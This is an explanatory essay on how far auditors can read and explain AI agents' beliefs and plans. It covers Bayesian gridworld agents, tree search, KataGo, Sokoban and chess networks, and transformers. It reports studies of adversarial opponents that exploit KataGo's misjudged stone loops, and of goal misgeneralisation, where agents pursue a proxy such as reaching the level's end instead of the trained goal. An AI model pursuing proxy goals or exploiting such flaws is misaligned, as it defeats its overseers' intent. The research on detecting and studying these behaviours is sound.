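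Other agents had similar beliefs but used them differently. Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In 50 runs it never found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides explains that it keeps waiting on a tile long after four failures have all but ruled it out, and that it cannot plan a route to a distant one. The minimum description length (MDL) agent acts on the simplest hypothesis that the evidence has not completely ruled out. "Simplest" here means first in a list of tiles. The agent stood on the starting tile for an entire run because each failure cut that tile's probability to about a quarter of its previous value, but never to zero. An auditor looking at the display would have seen the agent waiting on the tile where a dispenser was least likely, and would have needed to know its decision rule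 to understand why.

Two conflicting results show that being able to read an agent's beliefs does not guarantee that we can explain its performance. Aslanides found that the reward-seeking agent earned considerably less with the Dirichlet class than with the location class, and attributed this to the agent having less prior knowledge. Aslanides and colleagues reported that the agent earned significantly more with the Dirichlet class, and also attributed this to its having less prior knowledge, which gives it more reason to explore. They do not explain why the result reversed.

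The other result, which puzzled Aslanides, was that with the location class, the Shannon and Square agents collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent. Their code differed from the reward-seeking agent's by one line, and the beliefs of all three could be inspected. He gave the reward-seeking agent's planner more than three times as many simulated futures and saw a similar result. He considered a bug in the planner but thought it implausible, and he left the question open.

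### When the true world is not on the list

The standard maze has exactly one dispenser with the stated payout, so the location class always contained the true hypothesis. Real designers can't count on that. Suppose the nine-cell grid has no dispenser, and the agent visits each cell once. Under each hypothesis, one of the nine failures had probability 1/4 and the other eight were certain, so the posterior returns to 1/9 for every cell. After five such rounds, or 45 visits, the display looks exactly as it did before the agent moved.

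As in Pacman, the posterior only ranks the hypotheses against each other and assigns no probability to "none of these". An auditor needs the probability that the whole mixture assigned to what happened. The software already calculates this at every step, since Bayes' rule divides by it. For five rounds without a reward, it is $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024.

A natural way to track this is to convert each probability $p$ into a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits and add up the surprise over time. An alarm that reacts to single surprising events would never go off here, because even the least expected failure, on the last cell of a round, had a probability of 3/4.

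The raw total is misleading as well. Five empty rounds add up to 10 bits, but an agent that spends the same 45 steps on a dispenser that works exactly as described accumulates about 37 bits, because nobody can predict which visits will produce a reward. The Shannon agent, which seeks surprise, had a similar problem. When Aslanides placed a tile that produced random observations next to the starting position, the agent stopped exploring to watch it. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored the tile because it could learn nothing about the maze from noise.

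Two checks do work on the empty grid. The first compares forecasts with outcomes over many steps. The mixture's forecast probabilities of reward sum to about 6.3 over the five rounds, but no reward arrived. The second scores a rival model from outside the class. The hypothesis that there is no dispenser gives probability 1 to what happened at every step, so the evidence favours it over the mixture by 1,024 to 1. The second check is more sensitive, but someone has to think of the rival model.

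Comparing forecasts with outcomes also reveals when the agent assumes the wrong reward probability. If the dispenser gives a reward on 25% of visits rather than the assumed 75%, the first reward still moves the posterior to 1 on the correct cell, where it stays. The displayed location is correct, but over 40 further visits the agent expects about 30 rewards and gets about 10.

Neither check helps if the agent never encounters evidence against its beliefs. Suppose the maze has a second dispenser that always pays. An agent with the location class that finds the 75% dispenser first is certain that there is no other, so it stays there, and everything it sees afterwards matches its forecasts. Aslanides and colleagues show a similar case in a 20 × 20 maze, where an agent settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. That agent used the Dirichlet class, whose display leaves unexplored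 tiles white, so an auditor could see where it had not looked. The location class would show those unexplored tiles as ruled out.

### A belief the agent never tests

A prior can lead an agent to avoid the evidence that would correct it, even when the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXIjs also has trap tiles, which look like floor but hold the agent forever and take away 5 points per step. Aslanides put the agent in a maze without traps, but gave it a prior in which the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably traps. Over six steps, the usual planning horizon, the agent would lose 6 points by waiting in the corner and 30 by being trapped. It stayed in the corner for the whole run.

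Nothing the agent observes in the corner can change its beliefs. Every hypothesis predicts the same walls and the same loss of 1 point, so each update multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor and leaves the posterior equal to the prior. The mixture predicts every step with certainty, so its surprise is zero throughout, and by that measure the agent has a perfect model of its world.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing can happen to AIXI. They call such a prior dogmatic. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any universal mixture $\xi$, meaning one that gives some weight to every computable environment. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. The new mixture is

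$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. The posterior probability of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 99% for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, and the value of an action is a weighted average of the rewards that follow it. Departing from $\pi$ has a value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because an agent that departs gets no reward in $\nu$. As long as $\xi$ predicts a value above $\varepsilon$ for following $\pi$, the best action is always to keep following it. On a bandit, such a prior can keep the agent pulling any lever that gives any reward. In a task that rewards correct guesses of the next bit, it can keep AIXI following a policy that guesses only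 one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

The new mixture is still universal, so the true environment has a positive prior probability. The agent learns to predict the rewards of its own actions correctly, but it doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter note that the result applies to Bayesian agents generally if the designer may choose any weights. The main exception is when no environment in the class makes mistakes permanent and the agent looks ever further ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing every environment with another that differs only in punishing departures from $\pi$.

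An auditor of the gridworld agent would notice the dogmatic belief, because the hypotheses are named and one has "trap" in its name. The posterior alone would not show that the belief rests on no evidence, but the auditor can find this out by comparing it with the prior. AIXIjs makes this easy by plotting the total information the agent has gained, which would stay at zero for the agent in the corner. If an agent is confident but has gained no information, its confidence came from whoever wrote the prior. The auditor can also replay the same history with a different prior and see whether the agent still chooses to wait. The dogmatic belief would be much harder to find in AIXI's own class, because it would be a weight on unlabelled programs.

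These checks show that the belief is untested, not that it is false. The direct test is to make the agent explore. Some designs do this automatically, such as BayesExp, which switches to seeking information whenever it expects to gain enough. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must then take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent in the corner is right to stay there if the traps are real, but its record so far would be the same whether or not they are. AIXIjs draws the agent's beliefs over the true maze, so viewers can see whether the traps are real, but an auditor of an agent in the real world would have no such map.

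## Does a readable world model explain the action the planner picks?

The agent in the corner stayed there because its planner compared a loss of 6 points with a loss of 30. To explain an action, an auditor has to follow that comparison as well as the beliefs behind it. The corner agent's comparison takes two short sums, but MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action from hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.

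### How the planner chooses

AIXI's formula covers every possible future up to the horizon. Veness and colleagues' planner draws a sample of futures from the context trees and stores the early part of each in a separate search tree. The search tree has a decision node wherever the agent acts and a chance node wherever the environment responds. Each node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it (its visit count) and the average reward those simulations went on to collect (its value estimate).

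A simulation begins with selection, a walk down the tree from the present history. At a decision node with history $h$, the planner tries any untested action first. Otherwise it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the action's value estimate, $T(h)$ and $T(ha)$ are visit counts, $m$ is the number of steps left before the horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The first term is larger for actions that have done well so far, the second is larger for actions with few visits, and $C$ sets the balance between them. At a chance node, the planner samples a percept from the context trees' forecast.

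When the walk produces a percept that is new at that point, the planner adds a node for it (expansion). It then acts at random until the horizon, with the context trees still supplying the percepts (rollout). Finally, it goes back up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average with the collected reward (backup). During a simulation, the planner updates the context trees on imagined percepts as if they were real, then undoes these changes afterwards. This lets it estimate the value of information, because an informative percept changes the forecasts for later steps in the same simulation. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest value estimate.

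An auditor who saves the search tree can see a visit count and a value estimate for every available action, along with the sampled futures that branch from it. The tree doesn't include the steps of the rollouts, only their total reward, and the simplest version of the program erases the tree before the next decision. The record can also be long. Near-optimal play in the tiger task took 25,000 simulations and 10.6 seconds per decision on an eight-core workstation, compared with 500 simulations and 0.3 seconds in the 4 × 4 grid. With the five-step horizon that Veness and colleagues set for the tiger task, a full log of one decision would contain 125,000 simulated steps.

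The agent chooses some actions at random instead of using the planner, so the world model can't explain them. Ideal Bayesian exploration requires planning over a horizon too long to compute, so the agent sometimes acts randomly during training instead. In the tiger task, it still did so 36% of the time after 10,000 cycles.

### Whether to listen again

The tiger task is small enough to plan exactly. With 10 points for the gold, a loss of 100 for the tiger and reports that are right 85% of the time, opening the door that seems safe after one report is worth

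$$0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5.$$

A second report that agrees with the first raises the probability to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)\approx0.970$ and the value of opening to about +6.7. A third agreeing report would raise them to 0.995 and +9.4.

After two matching reports, opening the door has a positive expected reward, but listening once more might be better. Opening a door also starts a new game with the tiger placed at random, so an agent that keeps listening has less time for later games. For each choice, the table shows the total reward that an agent can expect before the horizon if it knows the rules and plans perfectly.

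| Steps left, including this one | Open now | Listen again | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | −1.0 | Open |
| 2 | 5.7 | 6.6 | Listen |
| 3 | 4.7 | 6.6 | Listen |
| 4 | 9.4 | 5.8 | Open |
| 5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | Listen |

An auditor who knows only the agent's belief cannot predict its action or explain it afterwards, because the best action also depends on how many steps or games remain. In each of the following cases, the agent believes with 97% probability that the tiger is behind a particular door. With four steps left, opening at once leaves three, which is just enough to hear two more reports and open a door in a second game. With five, the agent can listen first and still fit in the second game. Over an unlimited future, an agent that opens as soon as one side leads by two reports averages 1.08 points per step, and one that waits for a lead of three averages 0.98. If there were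 only one game, waiting would be better, with an expected total of 5.2 points against 4.0.

Even the belief and the horizon together may not explain the action. MC-AIXI-CTW averaged 1.12 points per cycle over 5,000 test cycles. An agent that always waited for a lead of three would average about 1.10 even if it never met the tiger, so MC-AIXI-CTW probably opened a door at a lead of two most of the time. With a five-step horizon, however, perfect planning favours listening again at that point. Sampling could explain the discrepancy. The two choices differ by only 0.7 points, which the selection formula scales down to 0.0013, while its second term is still about $0.03\,C$ after 10,000 visits. Unless $C$ is very small, the planner will simulate both actions about equally often, and the visit counts will not show which is better. The value estimates are also averages over everything the planner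 tried, including simulations in which it later opened the wrong door to explore. They approach the true values only as the number of simulations grows without limit.

The reader also supplies the explanation "it opened the right-hand door because it was 97% sure that the tiger was on the left". The planner's forecasts come from trees with no variable for the tiger, and the planner computes only that about 97% of the simulations that open the right-hand door at this point return the code for gold. The explanation is a fair translation as long as the forecasts match those of someone who reasons about a tiger, which an auditor would have to check.

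### One model and two planners

Veness and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the planner while keeping the same kind of model. They replaced tree search with a simpler method that tries each action once, continues at random to the horizon, and averages the results over many simulations. Both versions had the same horizon, amount of experience and number of simulations.

In the tiger task, the change made almost no difference. Tree search averaged 1.12 and the simpler planner 1.11. This is probably because a random action loses 30.3 points on average whatever the agent believes, since it is equally likely to be listening, opening the tiger's door or opening the other. The random continuations therefore add the same amount to every action's value, and the simpler planner picks the action with the best expected immediate reward. It listens, losing 1 point each time, until opening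 a door has a higher expected reward, which happens after two matching reports. This behavior is sensible, even though the planner gives no weight to what it might hear.

In the extended tiger task, a readable world model does not explain the action the planner picks. The agent starts on a chair, can get useful reports only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. The gold is worth 30 points. Tree search averaged 3.97 points per cycle, while the simpler planner averaged −0.97, almost exactly what an agent would get by sitting and listening forever. Standing up helps only if the agent then chooses the right door, but in the simpler planner's simulations it chooses at random, which loses 35 points on average. An auditor could read from this agent's context trees where the tiger probably was, but not why the agent stayed in its chair, because the reason was the planner's assumption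 about the agent's future behaviour.

An auditor can find such causes by rerunning the planner on the same history, changing the horizon, the rollouts or the random seed, and seeing whether the action changes. At 10.6 seconds per decision, rerunning one decision in the tiger task ten times takes less than two minutes.

### When a network judges the positions

Random rollouts are a poor guide in harder tasks. Veness and colleagues tried replacing them with a learned prediction of what the planner would do, which improved results in the cheese maze. Go programs depend on learning far more heavily. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, combined tree search with neural networks. KataGo, a later open-source program, has a single network with two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each next move, which guides which moves the search examines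 first. The value head estimates the chance of winning, so the search can evaluate a position without playing the game to the end.

The lines in such a program's search tree are easy to follow, since each is a sequence of board positions that any player can replay. But each line usually ends in a number from the network. That number condenses an enormous quantity of games, and nobody can say in detail how it depends on them. A program could pick out a few lines that agree with the number and offer them as the reason for it. They might convince a reader, but they would explain the network's judgement only superficially. Much of the program's skill is in that judgement. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), KataGo's network without search plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe.

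Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit KataGo, and their results show when a search tree reveals an error. One opponent got the network, playing without search, to pass when ending the game meant losing it. This happened in 247 of 250 games, and each time the value head estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. KataGo was no longer vulnerable to this opponent when it used 32 or more visits per move. Two consecutive passes end the game, so a short search can replace the network's estimate with the actual score.

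Another opponent attacked large groups of stones that form a closed loop, groups the network wrongly evaluates as safe. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is far stronger than any human, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. This opponent is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. In the game they analysed most closely, Wang and colleagues thought even someone with a few months' experience might have found the move that would have saved KataGo's group.

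For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Anyone reading the search tree before then would have seen thousands of simulations favouring the losing move. All of those simulations relied on the same network and shared its mistake, so they were not independent evidence.

More search helped when the capture was close. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from lost games in which KataGo still had one last chance to win. KataGo chose wrongly in all ten with 1,600 visits, but correctly in eight with 500,000. After further training, the opponent made its capture an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

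Many enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo to analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. That is only weak evidence against reading search trees to find flaws, because loops are rare in normal play and few people were looking for them. Once the flaw was known, Wang and colleagues looked for it inside the network by comparing activity on pairs of almost identical positions, one with a loop and one with the loop broken. They found a clear difference in a few channels of the 26th layer.

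The weakness has also remained after several attempts to remove it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of KataGo whose developers had added loops to its training, another that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer. A new opponent was trained against each. At 65,536 visits per move, these opponents won 56%, 42% and 78% of games respectively, all by attacking loops. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two network types, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

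Another of their attacks suggests that a network may not take a labelled input into account. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and KataGo's network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal. An opponent still won 91% of games at 512 visits by luring KataGo into giving up two stones when this rule prevented it from recapturing. An auditor who saw the input might reasonably have assumed that the network took the rule into account.

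A search tree is much stronger evidence when its lines end in a settled result. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) used programs that search until they have proved whether a group of stones survives. In one problem, which involves a rare pattern of sacrifice and recapture, the network's value estimates were badly wrong, possibly because its training data contained few examples. The bad estimates appear to have made the search harder, but one solver still reached the answer after 522,342 nodes and another after 46,557. The network affected how long the proof took, but not whether it was correct. Such proofs are feasible for a local problem on a Go board, but seldom for a whole game.

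### Summaries of a search tree

An auditor can't read 25,000 simulations, so they need a summary. A useful one would list the main outcomes of the chosen action with their probabilities and rewards, along with the same figures for the best alternative. Showing only the line of play with the most visits can leave out important outcomes. In the tiger task after two matching reports, that line might be "open the right-hand door, find the gold, gain 10 points". It would omit the 3% of simulations in which the agent meets the tiger, which reduce the action's value to 6.7 points and make the choice difficult.

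Newer methods let the auditor ask questions. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that raw tree statistics are hard for users to interpret. Earlier methods relied on hand-written logical constraints that someone had to update whenever the problem changed. Their system uses a language model to sort a question into one of several categories and check whether the saved tree contains enough evidence to answer it. If the tree does not, the system extends the search in the relevant direction. It then writes an explanation based on visit counts, value estimates and measures of risk.

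Extending the search can help answer a question such as "why not listen again?" when the planner hardly explored that option. But the planner didn't have the new branches when it chose its action, so an explanation that relies on them describes what it would have found with more time. An auditor would need the system to mark which evidence the agent had when it acted. The new branches also use the same forecasts and evaluation of positions as the old ones, so they can repeat the same errors. If someone asked such a system whether KataGo's loop of stones was in danger, an accurate summary of the tree would report a chance of winning above 99%.

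## How much can be recovered from an end-to-end trained policy?

KataGo's search tree repeats its network's mistakes, so an auditor has to examine the network's internals to find their cause. Researchers have done this with several policies trained end to end to play a game. They recovered more than one might expect from the bandit network's 512 unlabelled numbers, but each result took specialist work and applies to a narrow setting.

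### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and playing well requires planning ahead. Much of the work on this game concerns a network design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which learns by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model or planner. One version, trained by the research organisation FAR.AI, has 1.29 million parameters. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 96 channels that each hold one number per square.

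Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and found a recognisable pattern in 75. The last column below shows how often overwriting a group's values made the agent take a different action, for groups with a separately reported score.

| What a high value on a square marks | Channels | Success of overwriting |
|---|---|---|
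| Direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 | 86.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave the square | 10 | 53.2% |
| Two or more of these directions combined | 29 | – |
| The agent's next action, at its own square | 4 | 98.9% |
| The agent's next action, on every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Position of a target, a box or the agent | 8 | – |
| No pattern found | 21 | – |

The channels in the first three rows hold the network's plan. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the values a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the gap.

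Because each plan channel has a plain meaning, the researchers could also interpret the weights that connect the channels. The network starts a path by raising values next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend the path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it. When there are two paths for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, the network chose "down", whose weights are slightly larger than those for "right".

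This explains well why the agent acted as it did, and it also supports predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger extension weights would keep longer paths stable. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

Inspecting the weights also reveals something about what the network pursues. The plan channels do not record path length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that path is the first to connect a box with a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the difference between the learned value and the training reward as harmless here, but scores on ordinary levels would not have revealed it.

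They call their account partial, and 21 channels remain unexplained. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks of the same design, using a simple automatic method to label the channels.

The work also built on two earlier studies in which researchers had to guess what to look for. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and guessed that it might store, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. They tested this with linear probes, small classifiers (160 parameters each) trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while running). They took the correct labels from where the boxes later went in 3,000 episodes. Probes that used the activations did far better than probes given only the board, so the probes were not simply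 computing the plan from the board.

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random changes of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 200 levels of each type came from 25 hand-made designs, rotated and reflected.

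Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on the FAR.AI network and could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also looked for a mechanism that compares the values of rival plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not choose among several plans. A year later, the work on individual channels showed two rival paths represented in the same network, along with the weights that make one suppress the other. Failing to find a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

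### Look-ahead that loses to a habit

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines tree search with a network that plays well even without the search. The network has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each of its 15 layers straight to the output stage to find which move the network would choose if it stopped there. The moves generally improved with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 2,268 for the full network.

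In many chess puzzles, the network had the winning move in a middle layer but then chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and in almost half of them the winning move led to checkmate.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) showed that the network can look ahead. They took puzzles with one best sequence of moves and focused on the square where the player's second move would land. When they replaced the activations on that square with those from a slightly altered position, the probability of the correct first move fell sharply, for example from 50% to 13%. Doing the same on any unrelated square lowered it, on average, from 50% to no lower than about 37%. They also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million, that often carries information from the second move's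 square back to the first move's square. A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern, so the look-ahead was working. A preference in the late layers for safe play changed the answer. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, its value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

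An auditor who found the look-ahead and stopped there would have predicted the wrong move in all of these positions. An explicit-model agent such as MC-AIXI-CTW is programmed to take its planner's highest-valued action, except when it deliberately explores at random. In a trained network, the auditor also has to check whether the plan determines the action.

Jenner and colleagues' experiments took only about a day of computing, but preparing the data took more thought. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because easier puzzles might not require look-ahead. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they leave open how it decides which moves to examine. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process positions up to seven moves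 ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

### What does the network pursue?

If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, you can't tell from good scores which one the network has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They called this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

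The same thing happened in other games. In one, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned rewards only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

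Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent also pursued coins in the rest of the level. Finding and reducing the problem did not require looking inside the network, but someone had to realise that "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were different aims and build a level that separated them. In a more complicated task, people may not think of the aims they need to separate.

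Like many end-to-end trained agents, the CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic responded to a location. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have been wrong about what drives its actions.

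An easier way to investigate is to draw a saliency map, which colours each part of the screen by how strongly it affects the network's output. The map is easy to over-interpret. During CoinRun's training, the coin stood next to a wall, so a bright patch at the right-hand end could mean that the agent wants the coin or that it heads for the wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used such maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed using each explanation to predict what the agent would do if one thing in the game were different, then making that change. They applied this method to three types of map on Atari games and concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but do not establish them.

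Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. The network has 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese in mazes where, during training, it was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes divide, to predict which it would choose. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have both goals, and its distance from the cheese helps determine which one it pursues.

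About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred direction at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 values in the 128 channels to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

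This control was incomplete. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than editing all 11 channels. Other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The circuits that Mini and colleagues identified serve only the agent's aim of reaching the cheese, and an auditor would be more concerned about its other aim, reaching the corner. In the AIXIjs gridworld, by contrast, changing one line of code replaced the agent's aim.

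### Networks whose right answer is known

Games like these have no exact Bayesian solution to compare a network with. The closest like-for-like comparison uses simpler tasks, where an explicit calculation and a trained network perform equally well.

The bandit networks, whose memory translated into the explicit agent's state, are an example. Mikulik and colleagues also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this kind of training. Once a network behaves optimally on average over the training tasks, no adjustment can increase its expected reward, so training leaves it unchanged. This is a reason to expect networks trained on other tasks to match the explicit agent's behaviour too, provided training reaches that point. The result does not show how a network will store its beliefs, or how it will behave on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

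*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a similar comparison for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The training data came from a process with hidden states, like the tiger's location behind one of two doors. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. Together, the probabilities are called a belief state. In the tiger task, a single number, such as 0.97, specifies the belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points the observer can reach may form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

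The experimenters knew the process, so they could calculate this pattern in advance. They then looked for a linear map from the network's activations to the calculated beliefs. Under this map, the activations formed a shape that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The network had been trained only to predict the next symbol, without being given the hidden states or any explicit objective to keep probabilities for them.

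In both studies, researchers calculated the correct belief for many histories before looking for it in the network. They needed this target because 512 numbers can be combined into one in endlessly many ways, and most of the results mean nothing to a person. The Sokoban probes used the agent's later moves as labels instead of a Bayesian solution, and the chess probe used puzzles with known solutions. Auditors usually need help where no such answers exist. Probing works less well there because they have to guess what the network might be tracking, and a failed probe may only mean that the guess was wrong.

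### Transformers that learn to count

Sequences of symbols allow a direct comparison with the context trees. In an order-$k$ Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the previous $k$. Experimenters generate each training sequence from a new random chain, so a transformer can predict well only by estimating the chain's probabilities from the sequence in front of it. As *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) explains, the best possible prediction for a known order is a smoothed count. For two symbols, if $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed the present context, the probability of another one is

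$$\frac{b+\alpha}{a+b+2\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how the chains are drawn. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the bandit agent's rule, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives the rule at each leaf of a context tree.

Transformers learn to approximate this prediction in stages. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer whose error fell quickly, hardly changed for a long time, and then fell quickly again to near the Bayes-optimal level. At first the network seems to use only the overall frequency of each symbol. On the eight alternating bits in the earlier example, this rule would give a 1 a probability of 0.5, while counting what follows each symbol gives 0.9. Training was much faster on chains where overall frequencies carry no information, which suggests that learning the simpler rule delays learning the better one. An auditor who examined the network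 during the plateau would have found a different method from the one it finally learned.

If the order of the chain also varies, the network has to infer it. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers then follow the Bayes-optimal strategy, which weights each order's predictions by the posterior probability of that order, as in the calculation for the alternating bits.

The most direct comparison with CTW uses chains in which the relevant amount of history varies by pattern. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2026) used CTW's predictions as the standard. They constructed a transformer that implements CTW exactly, and found in experiments that transformers with two or more layers can learn the task. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A network could make nearly the same predictions as CTW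 by another method, and the two might then differ on sequences unlike those in training.

Training on such data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to count. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found that transformers below a certain size, or trained on too few chains, memorised the chains they had seen instead of estimating new ones. To tell whether a network is counting or memorising, one has to test it on chains outside its training data.

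If an auditor did establish that a network carries out CTW, its beliefs would be exactly as readable as those of an explicit CTW agent. Translating a network into an explicit model removes the difficulty of finding its beliefs, but doesn't make them easier to understand once found.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) extends the idea to the class of all programs. It trained networks on data from universal Turing machines running a wide range of programs, aiming to approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI is based. The results suggest that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies the robustness of these learned predictors. Comparing a network with the ideal is harder here because nobody can compute the ideal predictions exactly. An auditor can check whether the network predicts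 well, but has no exact set of correct beliefs to look for in its activations.

### A theorem about recovering world models

Another problem is that a probe learns from examples, so if it succeeds, the world model might be in the network, in the probe or partly in each. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points this out and takes a different approach. It proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can work out the rules of an agent's environment by giving the agent goals and watching which actions it chooses, without access to its weights or activations.

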